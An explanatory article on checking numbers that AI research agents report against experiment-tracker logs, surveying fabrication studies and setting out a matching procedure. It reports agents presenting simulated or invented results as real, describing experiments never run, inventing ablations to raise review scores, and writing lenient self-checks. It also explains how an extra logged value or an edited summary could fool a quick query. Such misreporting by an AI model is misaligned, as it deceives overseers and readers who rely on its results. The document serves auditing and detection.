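# Checking the Metrics AI Agents Report Against Experiment Tracker Logs

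## What is an experiment tracker, and what is being compared?

An experiment tracker is software that records the settings of each machine-learning experiment, the measurements taken during it, how it ended and the files it produced. Two common trackers are MLflow and Weights and Biases (W&B). They were originally meant for bookkeeping, since someone who trains forty versions of a model in a week will not remember which one scored 76% or what learning rate it used. The training code sends this information to the tracker as it runs.

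The record now has a second use, which is checking the numbers that AI agents report. An agent here is a large language model that writes code, runs it, looks at the output and decides what to do next, mostly without a person approving each step. Research agents run whole experiments this way, then write up the results in a message, a report or a full paper. The numbers in the write-up should match the numbers the experiment recorded, but they do not always. *FabScore*, a framework that tests the numerical claims in a paper against the paper's code, classified 21.2% of claims across 144 papers as fabricated.

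A reader can question a human analyst about a report. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, but may still use its numbers to decide whether to fund a research direction or adopt a method. A tracker gives these readers a record to check the numbers against, provided they can access it and someone does the checking.

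### Where an agent's numbers end up

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe one such agent in enough detail to trace a number from start to finish. They gave a single language model a neural-network design problem and let it work for about ten weeks, using roughly 150 training jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours.

In each experiment, the agent read its own research log, proposed one change, edited the code and wrote down the reason for the change and its budget. It then submitted a training job to a shared cluster and ended its turn. When the job finished, the agent searched the training log for the main metric and copied that number into its research log, along with the difference from the best result so far and a short interpretation. It kept the change if the number beat the current best and otherwise reverted the code.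 Meanwhile, a standard tracking service recorded the metrics for every epoch (one full pass through the training data).

After one experiment, the same measurement is stored in at least three places, which are the text log printed by the training script, the tracker, and the research log written by the agent. Many scripts also save a results file. Code produces all of these except the research log, which is written by a language model that can misread a line, pick the wrong metric or type something else. The loop that Safdar and Saadeldin publish has no step that compares the research log with the tracker. An error in the research log would do more damage than a wrong figure in a paper, because the decision to keep or revert a change depends on the copied number, and every later experiment starts from whatever the agent kept.

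### What a tracker stores, and who writes it

Trackers organize data by run. MLflow defines a run as one execution of a piece of code, such as a single call of a training script. MLflow stores a run's metadata (the ID, times, settings and metrics) separately from its artifacts (model weights, images, data files). The reference pages for MLflow's *REST API* and W&B's *class wandb.Run* show where each item comes from.

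| Item | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | A unique identifier | The tracker. W&B also accepts an ID that the user supplies |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and the like | The experiment code, or an automatic logging hook that the code switches on |
| Metric history | Every value of a metric, in order | The experiment code |
| Status | Running, finished, failed and so on | In MLflow, the program that calls the tracker. In W&B, mostly the tracker, from the exit code and from regular "heartbeat" signals |
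| Timestamps | Start and end of the run, time of each value | In MLflow, the calling program. W&B's own library notes the start |
| Artifacts | Output files | The experiment code, which creates and uploads them |

The experiment code supplies most of what the tracker records, and in agent research the agent writes that code. The tracker does restrict some changes to logged data. In MLflow, a setting cannot be changed once it is logged, and each new metric value is added to the history without replacing the old one. An agent that logged an accuracy of 0.762 therefore cannot change it to 0.943 through the ordinary logging call.

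It can, however, log 0.943 as an additional value. MLflow's basic query for a run returns only the value with the latest timestamp, and the caller sets the timestamp, so this query would then return 0.943. A separate query returns the whole history, where the odd value would stand out. W&B similarly keeps a full history and a short summary of each metric, and W&B's *Run*, the reference for reading stored runs, describes how a user can change the summary and save it afterwards. The same page gives two ways to read the history. One returns a sample, 500 points by default, and the other returns every record. Anyone writing an automatic check has to know which of these they are reading.

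Databricks, which hosts MLflow as a service, lists five values for a run's status: running, scheduled, finished, failed and killed. W&B's *Run states* adds "crashed", for a run that stopped sending heartbeats. Running out of memory is a common cause, but according to W&B's *Why is my run showing as crashed*, a long network outage can produce the same label while the process is still running. "Finished" means only that the program ended in an orderly way, so a script that evaluated a model on the wrong data can also be marked as finished.

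Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, call tracker logs "author-controlled" because the author chooses what to log and which runs to share, and can edit the logs before sharing them. They mean human authors, but the description fits an agent at least as well, especially under MLflow's default setup, which writes everything to a folder on the machine where the code runs.

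Other designs don't let the agent write the records. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system in which a separate control program manages each trial and adds one record per trial to a ledger that only accepts additions. Over 1,445 trials on six tasks, the ledger preserved failures as well as successes, including one experimental condition in which all 120 trials failed, which an agent keeping its own records could have left out.

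### An example with three runs

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) illustrates the basic problem with an example in which a report claims 94.3% accuracy but the metrics file contains 76.2%. The paper gives only those two numbers, so the following runs are a hypothetical example of what could have produced them.

In run A, an agent trains a classifier for five epochs. After each epoch, the code logs the validation accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model labels correctly. Runs B and C repeat run A with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the model's starting weights.

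| Run | Logged validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 0.741, 0.758, 0.771, 0.766, 0.762 |
| B | ends at 0.748 |
| C | ends at 0.755 |

All three runs have the status "finished", and a results file exists. The agent reported a validation accuracy of 94.3%. Trackers usually store accuracy as a fraction, so run A's final 0.762 is the 76.2% in Chen's example. Nothing in the table is close to 94.3%, whether the agent meant the last value, the best one or the mean over seeds.

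### Four checks

People use the word "verified" for several quite different tests of a reported number, and the example comes out differently under each.

A **file check** tests whether the experiment left behind the files it was supposed to. The example passes because its results file exists and opens. Chen's system, EviBound, does this against MLflow's own records. It looks up the run ID, confirms that the status is "finished" and goes through the list of required artifacts. Run A would pass each of these steps. If the task specification asks for it, EviBound can also test whether a logged metric lies in a permitted range; Chen's sample specification requires a validation loss between 0 and 5. But this tests only the logged value, not the reported number. If the task required an accuracy of at least 0.7, run A's logged 0.762 would pass and the 94.3% could stay in the report.

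A **metric check** tests whether a reported number matches the logged value it is supposed to describe. The number in the example fails because it differs from run A's final value by 18.1 percentage points. The check takes little effort, since it only requires reading what the tracker already holds. But it depends entirely on the log, so if buggy code had logged 0.943, the report would have matched.

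**Recomputation** checks the score itself by running evaluation code that the agent cannot change on the saved model or its predictions. In *ScientistOne*'s (2026) audit of 75 papers, one AI-written paper gave its method a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scale runs from 0 to 1. The system had computed that number as an internal quantity (a sum of squared lengths) and presented it as the benchmark score. When the auditors ran the official evaluator on the submitted code, it crashed because the code did not produce a valid solution. A metric check might well have missed this, since the number was a real output of the system's own code. For run A, recomputation would mean loading the saved model and scoring it again on the validation set, which works only if somebody kept the model.

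A **rerun** repeats the whole experiment to see whether the result comes back. It is the most thorough of the four tests for some purposes, but it is poorly suited to catching a misreported number. Run B differs from run A only in its seed and ends 1.4 points lower. A rerun that ended at 75% would therefore be no evidence against a report of 76.2%, although it would still make a report of 94.3% very implausible.

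Reruns are hard to interpret. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that gives feedback on scientific papers, tried to reproduce experimental claims by executing code, and compared the results with the numbers in the papers rather than with tracker logs. For prominent papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, 132 of 167 reproduction plans ran, but only 19 matched the reported figure. For a set of AI-written papers, only 18 of 86 plans ran, but 13 of those matched. The mismatches are not enough to conclude that most of the ICML results were misreported, because a different software version, an undocumented setting or chance can also cause a mismatch.

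A successful rerun also doesn't prove which run produced the reported numbers. Keita and Homan make this point about artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test the code behind a conference paper. Its badges for working code certify that the code can produce results, but the paper's numbers could still have come from a different, luckier run.

All four checks apply to single numbers, but many research claims are about the difference between two. Runs B and C, for example, end 0.7 points apart. If an agent credited a gap like this to a new optimizer, both numbers could match the tracker exactly and the claim could still be wrong, because the two runs might also differ in their training data. *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026) points out that even for teams that already use trackers, a comparison between two valid, well-documented runs can be invalid. It proposes a separate verifier that checks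 whether the two runs share the same data, evaluator and starting point, except where someone has approved a difference.

### Recording is automatic, comparing is not

Checking a metric takes little effort, but it isn't done routinely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, explains why. A tracker records exactly what the code sends to it. If the agent's report differs from the log, an auditor will discover this only by comparing the two, and "nothing in the tracker forces that comparison". The tracker has no access to the report, so reconciling the two is left to the agent, and Ding and colleagues judge that agents rarely do it.

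An outside auditor could check an agent's reported metrics, but only with a record of the run. Ding and colleagues examined what the developers of 24 runnable research systems had made public. Twenty (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released random seeds or execution traces (logs of what happened during a run). Code alone is poor evidence for a reported number, because an agent can invent a result and still leave behind a plausible repository. To detect this, an auditor needs a logged run with a fixed seed and an output file to compare with the reported number.

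The percentages are rough. One person did the main coding, using the full text of each paper and any released code. A second person recoded ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed on the released artifacts 90% of the time. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. Five of the 24 systems come from neighboring fields such as chemistry and materials science, but leaving them out changes little. Eight of the remaining 19 (42%) released seeds or traces.

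The 38% figure probably overstates the share of systems whose reported metrics can be checked against public records. Seeds help with a rerun, but they contain no logged values to compare with a report, and at least one of the nine systems, ResearchAgent, released seeds without traces. At most eight of the 24 systems could therefore support such a check. At least eleven released code with neither seeds nor traces, so an outsider who doubts one of their numbers will usually have to rerun the experiment and accept the random variation.

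## How often do agents report numbers that contradict their own records?

The best available estimate is that about one claim in forty contradicts the agent's own records. It comes from results files and text logs that accompany AI-written papers, since none of the main studies used a tracker's database. Other studies give figures as high as 80%, but they count whole papers or tasks and include problems other than wrong numbers, such as a paper describing a method its code does not implement.

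### One claim in forty

The estimate is based on *FabScore*, which uses a coding agent to check a paper in four stages:

1. The agent lists the paper's claims: each number in a table, each numerical result in the text of the results section, and each figure. It skips settings such as the batch size, and numbers in the text that repeat a table.
2. It reads the code and any stored logs, looking for contradictions with the paper. Some claims get their verdict here.
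3. For the remaining claims, it runs the relevant experiments.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The reported result differs from what the experiment produced |
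| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds some relevant material, but not enough to decide |

A claim can have several faults but gets only one verdict. Data fabrication takes priority over experiment fabrication, which takes priority over result fabrication.

The agent extracted 6,978 claims from 144 papers. It verified 50.0% of them and could not settle 28.8%. The remaining 21.2% were 1,174 cases of experiment fabrication, 206 of result fabrication and 99 of data fabrication.

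Only the 206 cases of result fabrication (3.0% of all claims) are about the reported result itself. In 85.9% of them (about 177), the reported value conflicts with a log or results file already stored in the repository. For example, one paper reports a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in its results file is 2.2. In another 10.2% (about 21), the reported value conflicts with what the code produced when the agent ran it again.

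The 177 claims are 2.5% of the total, or one in forty. Excluding the claims that the agent could not settle raises the share to 3.6%.

For these papers, 2.5% is probably too low. Under the priority rule, a claim that rests on a wrong formula and also contradicts the log is counted only as experiment fabrication, not as a conflict with the log. The breakdown by reason is also rough, because a language model sorted the cases and the paper describes no human check of that sorting.

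### Differences between sources

The papers came from five sources. AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026) are automated research systems. The other two sources are accepted and rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author but let humans help.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Any fabrication | Result fabrication | Not settled | Papers with at least one fabrication |
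|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 2.4% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 21.2% | 3.0% | 28.8% | 47.9% |

Overall fabrication rates vary widely between sources, but rates of result fabrication stay between 0.4% and 5.4%. The sources also rank differently on the two measures. AI Scientist has a moderate overall rate but the highest rate of result fabrication. *FabScore* says AI Scientist probably fabricated no data because it worked with fixed datasets and ready-made code templates, but a template doesn't stop a model from writing the wrong number in a table.

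The accepted conference papers had a low fabrication rate partly because evidence was missing, which left the agent unable to settle 68.5% of their claims. Of the claims it did settle, 37% were fabrications, compared with 64% for the rejected papers. FARS did best by a wide margin. The agent verified 97.9% of FARS's claims and found only about five fabrications, all wrong results, in three papers.

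### How reliable are the verdicts?

Six people with AI research experience checked the fabrications that the agent found in 30 randomly chosen papers. Two of them independently examined each case and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144 cases, a precision of 98.6%. In 23 of the confirmed cases, they disagreed with the agent about the type of fabrication, mostly because the agent classified as result fabrication what they considered experiment fabrication.

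Precision is the share of accusations that were correct. The agent's recall, the share of all fabrications it finds, is unknown because nobody searched the papers for fabrications it had missed.

The same test suggests that Claude Code missed many fabrications. A second coding agent, Codex, checked the same 30 papers and flagged 337 fabrications, of which the reviewers confirmed 270. They confirmed only 142 of Claude Code's. If both agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the real cases. *FabScore* used Claude Code for all 144 papers because it made far fewer false accusations than Codex, so the 21.2% figure is more likely too low than too high.

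Reviewers who rely on a paper's text miss most of these problems. The coding agent found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of the 54 sampled Agents4Science submissions. AI reviewers had assessed these submissions and flagged 142 of the fabrications (13.8%). They flagged a larger share of result fabrications (32.5%) than of experiment fabrications (10.2%). Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% did so because the paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% because the text did not match the code.

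### Why "fabrication" need not mean lying

*FabScore* uses "fabrication" for any discrepancy between a paper and its code, or between the reported results and the real ones, even if nobody made up a number. A programming bug can therefore count as experiment fabrication. Wrongly implemented formulas account for 24.0% of that category. Some cases look worse than mistakes, such as code that fills in a fixed value instead of computing a metric.

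If an agent tests models A and B correctly but prints B's score in A's row, these rules classify the swap as result fabrication. The prompt for the checking agent describes such a swap as "deliberate", but the procedure doesn't examine why it happened, so a copying error gets the same verdict as a lie.

### Most papers fail a stricter test

Counting whole papers gives much higher rates. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. For each problem, a scientist proposed a follow-up to an existing paper and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Each agent submitted one paper per problem, with code and execution logs, for a total of 135 submissions.

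The agents' instructions listed the integrity conditions, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit and could return to their work for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission by opening the files and answering a list of questions. It did this four times, and a submission passed a question only if at least three of the four answers were favorable. A submission had to pass every integrity question to pass the integrity gate.

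Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the gate. Eleven were by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had none. The all-or-nothing rule explains only a minority of the failures. If 90% of the questions had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed, all from the same three agents.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping groups. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match its code; in 85 (63%), its numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, it claimed work the agent had not completed. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones. Numbers contradicted the evidence in none of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions, but in 14 of 15 from each of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

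Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the judge's answers to calculate how often each type of criterion failed. Code–paper alignment failed in 52% of the judged criteria, number traceability in 38% and the ban on hard-coded values in 1%. In two typical failures, one paper reported 400 training epochs where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds where the agent had run nine. The team also labeled individual numbers by hand and found that most of the unsupported ones were real values attached to the wrong result.

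The judge had only about 2.4 traceability criteria per submission, so it checked a few headline numbers and skipped most of the others. The 38% is therefore not a share of reported numbers. A paper could pass these criteria and still contain dozens of numbers that nobody had compared with a log.

Agents also checked their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the full work records of 64 submissions and found this problem in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script to confirm that all its planned runs had finished. The script used the list of runs the agent had launched instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

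### A second judge passed twice as many

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results, which is an obvious reason to want a second opinion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the benchmark's own questions and grading code. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

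Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents second and the open-weight agents (whose model files anyone can download) last, so a judge's favoritism toward its own model probably doesn't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's good result. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward the Anthropic agents, which could also be favoritism, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

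Chance may explain some of the disagreement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because each judge was consistent when it regraded a submission, but their second judge regraded only four. Lee and colleagues had tested the same two models as judges, running each model four times on each of 52 submissions. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 69.2%.

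No one has established which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with human experts, but they asked the experts about whether a paper met its goal, its main weaknesses and the quality of its science, not whether its numbers matched the logs. The pass rates of 12 and 6 out of 30 are also weak evidence about the whole benchmark, because the sample deliberately included submissions that had passed.

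### Experiments that failed or never ran

The 80% figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 201 machine-learning research tasks taken from conference workshops. Running experiments for all of them would have been too much work, so the team picked ten by hand and gave them to Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of the ten, according to a judge made up of two language models.

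Chen and colleagues traced one case through the execution logs and found that the agent had failed to get the experiment running and generated simulated results instead. A human reviewer noticed that the scores were unrealistic, and the AI judge found the problem in the code. The agent continued to fabricate results even when explicitly instructed not to.

Ten tasks is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. More importantly, the eight-in-ten figure doesn't measure how often reports contradict records, because code that generates fake results can also log them.

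Some reported results have no record. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that takes an existing paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the outcome. It produced 18 papers, six from each of three starting points. The team compared the best-looking paper from each set with the code and the results files.

They give no error rate, and three selected papers would be too few to estimate one. But they found that the system had described additional experiments it never ran, even though its instructions forbade this. These descriptions were in the analysis and ablation sections, which readers are less likely to check than the main results. An ablation removes part of a method to see how much it matters.

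Miyai and colleagues also identified one cause, which was feedback from an AI reviewer that commented on each draft before the writing agent revised it. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data helped only when it also had a detailed, well-structured summary of the real results. The team also had a program convert the results files directly into ablation tables, which greatly reduced copying errors, although they don't say by how much.

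A high review score did not guarantee accurate numbers either. For one starting point, an AI reviewer scored two of the unselected papers higher than the selected one, but inspection showed that those two contained more invented numbers and claims.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | What it counts | Agents tested | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FabScore* | Claims | Several systems, 2024 to 2026 | Claude Code | 2.5% conflict with a stored log or file |
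| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Judged criteria | Nine agents, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 38% fail on number traceability |
| Lee and colleagues | Submissions | The same nine agents | GPT-6 Astra | 63% contain contradicted numbers |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two language models | 80% rest on synthetic or placeholder data |
| Miyai and colleagues | Problems in three selected papers | One system using Claude Code | The system's developers | No rate |

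A small error rate per claim can produce a large error rate per paper. The papers in *FabScore* have about 48 claims each. If each claim had an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the log, about 70% of the papers would contain at least one contradiction. The actual share is lower because errors cluster in certain papers, and fewer than half of the papers contain a fabrication of any kind. Still, the gap between 2.5% of claims and 63% of submissions is smaller than it looks.

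Failure rates for the same system vary with the method used to measure them. Chen and colleagues built the research system MLR-Agent for their benchmark, with Claude Code running its experiments. They found invalid results in eight of ten tasks. *FabScore* found at least one fabrication in 15 of 30 MLR-Agent papers, and result fabrication in 2.8% of the papers' claims. The two studies used different samples and defined failure differently.

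The tasks also differ in difficulty. AI Scientist modified a small code template, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* had to produce a complete study of an unsolved problem and could violate many more conditions. These differences make it hard to tell whether newer models report their results more accurately. FARS and GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, have the best results in their studies. But Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were also considered frontier models in August 2026, and nearly all of their submissions contained contradicted numbers.

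## How is a reported metric matched to a logged value?

To match a reported metric to a logged value, a checker has to turn a sentence into a query. The sentence "the classifier reaches 94.3% accuracy" gives a number and a metric, but not the run, the data, or whether 94.3% is the last value, the best one or an average. Without these details, the checker can't tell which logged values to compare the number with.

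### The procedure

1. Extract the claim. The checker writes down the number and its unit, the metric, the data split (training, validation or test data), the run or runs, and the aggregation rule.
2. Find each run by its ID. Names are less reliable: according to W&B's *Export data*, an ID has to be unique within its project, while a unique name is only a recommendation.
3. Find the metric and the split. A metric called "accuracy" could describe training data or validation data. MLflow lets the code attach a dataset to each value it logs, and Databricks' *Get a run* lists the dataset's name and digest (a fingerprint of its contents) among the fields of a metric. Both are optional. If they are empty and the metric's name doesn't settle the matter, the checker has to read the code.
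4. Apply the aggregation rule to the metric history.
5. Convert the result to the unit in the report. A logged 0.762 becomes 76.2%, or 23.8% if the report gives an error rate. Differences need more care, since a rise from 0.748 to 0.762 is 1.4 percentage points but a relative improvement of 1.9%.
6. Compare the two numbers, with a tolerance for rounding.
7. Return a verdict.

In pseudocode:

```
check(claim):
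    if the claim does not identify its runs, metric and split:
        return AMBIGUOUS

    for each run ID in the claim:
        read the run's status and the full history of the metric
        if the run or the history does not exist:
            return MISSING EVIDENCE
        if the claim implies a complete run and this one stopped early:
            return MISSING EVIDENCE

    rules   = the rule in the claim, or all common rules if it gives none
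    values  = the result of each rule, in the claim's units
    matches = the values within tolerance of the reported number

    if there are no matches:     return CONTRADICTION
    if the claim gives its rule: return AGREEMENT
    return AMBIGUOUS
```

A reported metric that is missing from the log and one that contradicts the log need separate verdicts because they call for different responses. If an agent reports a test accuracy but the run logged only validation accuracy, the number may be right and the agent may have failed to log it. Chen's EviBound returns only "passed" or "failed", although it attaches a reason such as "metric missing" or "metric out of range".

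Under the last three lines, a claim that doesn't state a rule can fail the check but can't fully pass it. It fails if its number fits none of the common rules, because the number is then wrong whichever one the agent meant. It can't fully pass because a match shows only that some rule produces the number. The first test is also strict, and returns every claim without a run ID for clarification. A checker could instead search all the runs for a match, but that creates other problems.

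### What each tracker returns by default

Step 4 requires the full metric history, but a tracker often returns something else first. The table covers MLflow, W&B and TensorBoard (2015), a program that plots training logs, made by the developers of the TensorFlow library.

| Source of the value | Default | How to get everything |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow, run query | One value per metric, the latest | Query the metric history |
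| W&B, summary | The last logged value, unless someone changed it | Read the history instead |
| W&B, `history()` | A sample of 500 points | `scan_history()` or the Parquet history file |
| TensorBoard, log reader | Up to 10,000 values per metric, or 10 if they are stored as "tensors" | Set the size limit to 0 |
| TensorBoard, dashboard | 1,000 points per curve | Use the log reader |

MLflow's official pages define a metric's "latest" value differently. In the MLflow Python documentation, it is the most recently logged value at the largest step, where a step is a counter (usually the epoch) that the code attaches to each value. Databricks defines it as the value with the latest timestamp, or the highest value if several share that timestamp.

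Usually one value fits both descriptions. But suppose run A logged its five epochs as steps 1 to 5, and a second script then reloaded the best model and logged its score of 0.771 under the same metric name without giving a step. MLflow sets a missing step to zero, so the query still returns 0.762, from step 5, if the Python documentation is accurate, but 0.771 if Databricks' description is. If an agent logged an invented 0.943 as an extra value, whether the query returned it would likewise depend on the step the agent gave and on which description is accurate.

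A checker can avoid the question by requesting the whole history and applying its own rule. Databricks' *List Metric History* limits each request to 25,000 values, so a long history takes several requests, and a program that stops after one may treat a value from the middle of training as the last one. Chen's verification step uses the quick query, so it would compare the agent's number with run A's latest value even if the agent had reported the best one.

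W&B's summary holds one value per metric, which is the last logged value by default, according to W&B's *Log summary metrics*. The code can set it to the minimum, maximum, mean or best value instead. It can also write a summary value directly, after which ordinary logging no longer updates it, according to W&B's *What is the difference between .log() and .summary?*. A summary accuracy of 0.771 for run A could therefore be legitimate but not the last value logged, in which case a checker that treated it as the final value would be wrong.

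If a user changes the summary after a run has ended, W&B does not keep the previous value. One example in W&B's export guide sets the accuracy of a finished run to 0.9. The logged history does not change, so the project's table of runs, which shows the summary, would then differ from the line plot, which shows the history. The history is therefore the better source for a metric check. Anyone who finds a mismatch between the summary and the history should read the code before calling it tampering.

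Sampling mainly affects checks of the best value. If W&B's 500 points were a random sample from a history of 10,000, they would have a 5% chance of including the single best value, so a truthful report of the best accuracy would usually look too high. W&B's *Why are steps missing from a CSV metric export* warns that exported spreadsheets can also omit points and recommends downloading the complete history as a Parquet file, a format for large tables.

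TensorBoard has no summary value, so the checker has to choose from the list of values, steps and times that its log reader returns. If there are more than 10,000 values, the reader keeps a sample that always includes the last value but may not include the best. A much lower limit applies if the program stored its ordinary numbers as "tensors" (arrays). The reader keeps only ten random points from these unless the user raises the limit, according to a reply in *EventAccumulator not showing scalar data while TensorBoard UI displays graphs correctly*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The person asking had found no numbers because the script looked only under "scalars".

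Databricks also offers tables that list the latest, highest and lowest value of each metric in each run. If even one logged value of a metric is NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), the tables show NaN as both its highest and lowest value. The metric's history still contains the real values.

### Smoothed curves

A number read off a chart may never have been logged, because both W&B and TensorBoard can smooth noisy line plots of training metrics. W&B's default method is an exponential moving average that accounts for the time between points. W&B also offers a plain exponential moving average, which its *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* describes as matching TensorBoard's.

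The plain version keeps a running average *m*. For each new value *x*, with a smoothing weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*m*ₙ = *w* · *m*ₙ₋₁ + (1 − *w*) · *x*ₙ

The average starts at zero, which would pull the first few points down, so the program plots *m*ₙ / (1 − *w*ⁿ) to correct for this. With a weight of 0.6, run A looks like this:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
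| Smoothed | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.763 |

The smoothed curve peaks at 76.4% in epoch 4, while the logged values peak at 77.1% in epoch 3. At the end of training, the smoothed value is 76.3% and the logged value is 76.2%, a difference that could be mistaken for rounding. By default, W&B draws the original data as a faint line behind the smoothed one, but a checker should take the numbers from the history, not the chart.

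### Resumed and unfinished runs

Training jobs often stop and restart, and the trackers differ in how they record this. Suppose run A logs 0.771 for epoch 3, stops during epoch 4 and restarts from a model saved after epoch 2. It then repeats epoch 3 and logs 0.764.

In MLflow, both values stay in the history. By default, TensorBoard's reader discards values "orphaned" by a TensorFlow restart, meaning those from steps after the point where the job resumed, so the 0.771 would disappear. W&B instead keeps the older value. According to a reply in the W&B community forum thread *Overwrite previously logged metrics when resuming a run*, the company deliberately prevented users from overwriting logged steps. A resumed run keeps its ID, and W&B's *Resume a run* describes it as continuing from the last step.

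The best accuracy of this run could therefore be 77.1% in one tracker and lower in another, even if the agent made no error. Reporting 77.1% would be odd in any case, because the model that achieved it was lost in the crash.

W&B is also testing a feature, described in *Rewind a run*, that lets users revise a run. Users have to request access to it. The feature cuts the history back to a chosen step, accepts new values from there and recalculates the summary, all under the same run ID. W&B archives the original and links to it from a field called "Forked From". A checker that has only the run ID will read the revised history unless it also looks at this field. Saving a copy of the history when the agent files its report would avoid the problem.

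A run that stopped early can pass a metric check because it still has a last value. If run A had crashed after epoch 3 and never resumed, MLflow's quick query would return 0.771, which would match a reported "final accuracy: 77.1%". The run's status should reveal the crash, though not always immediately. W&B takes about five minutes to mark a run as crashed after its process is killed. In the source code of MLflow 2.8, an older version, resuming a finished run sets its status back to "running" and removes its end time.

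It is safer to check the number of epochs as well as the run's status. If the settings specify five epochs and the history ends at three, the run can't support a claim about accuracy after five epochs, whatever its status. It can still support a claim about the best accuracy before the crash, so a checker shouldn't reject every number from a failed run.

### Which wordings the numbers support

In the running example, assume all three runs completed normally and the checker has read their full histories. Run A peaks at 77.1%. The final values of runs A, B and C are 76.2%, 74.8% and 75.5%, with a mean of 75.5%.

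| Claim in the report | Logged value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's final validation accuracy was 76.2% | 0.762 | Agreement |
| Run A's best validation accuracy was 77.1% | 0.771 | Agreement |
| Mean final validation accuracy over three seeds was 75.5% | 0.755 | Agreement |
| Run A's final validation accuracy was 77.1% | 0.762 | Contradiction |
| Run A's validation accuracy was 77.1% | 0.762 or 0.771 | Ambiguous |
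| Run A's test accuracy was 76.2% | None | Missing evidence |
| Run A's validation accuracy was 94.3% | 0.762 or 0.771 | Contradiction |

The number 77.1% appears in three rows, and each row gets a different verdict because of its wording alone. The mean over the three seeds is 75.5%, but run C also ends at exactly 75.5%, so "75.5% validation accuracy" on its own could refer to run C or to the mean of all three runs. The difference matters because a mean over three seeds is much better evidence of what the method usually achieves than a single run is.

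A checker can reject the 94.3% claim without knowing which rule the agent meant. The last, best, mean, median and smoothed values can't be higher than the highest logged value, which for run A is 0.771. The number may be a real measurement of something else, such as accuracy on the training data, but it isn't run A's validation accuracy.

### A score needs its rule

In the example, the choice of rule changes the result by less than two points. It can matter far more for an agent's benchmark score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) study this in *Rollout Cards* using rollouts, which are records of an agent's attempts at a task. They use "reporting rule" to mean the full method of turning these records into a score, including the aggregation rule, how each answer is graded, and how crashed attempts are treated.

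Masters and colleagues rescored the same published benchmark outputs under different existing rules. They used these outputs and agent traces, not a tracker's database.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Scoring code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Scoring code | 1.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Missing answers count as failures, or not at all | The gap between two systems shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
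| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules or a language model as grader | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (tool use) | Grading by the final database state or by the sequence of tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | "Pass" means above the median, or a gold medal | 34.2% becomes 13.3% |

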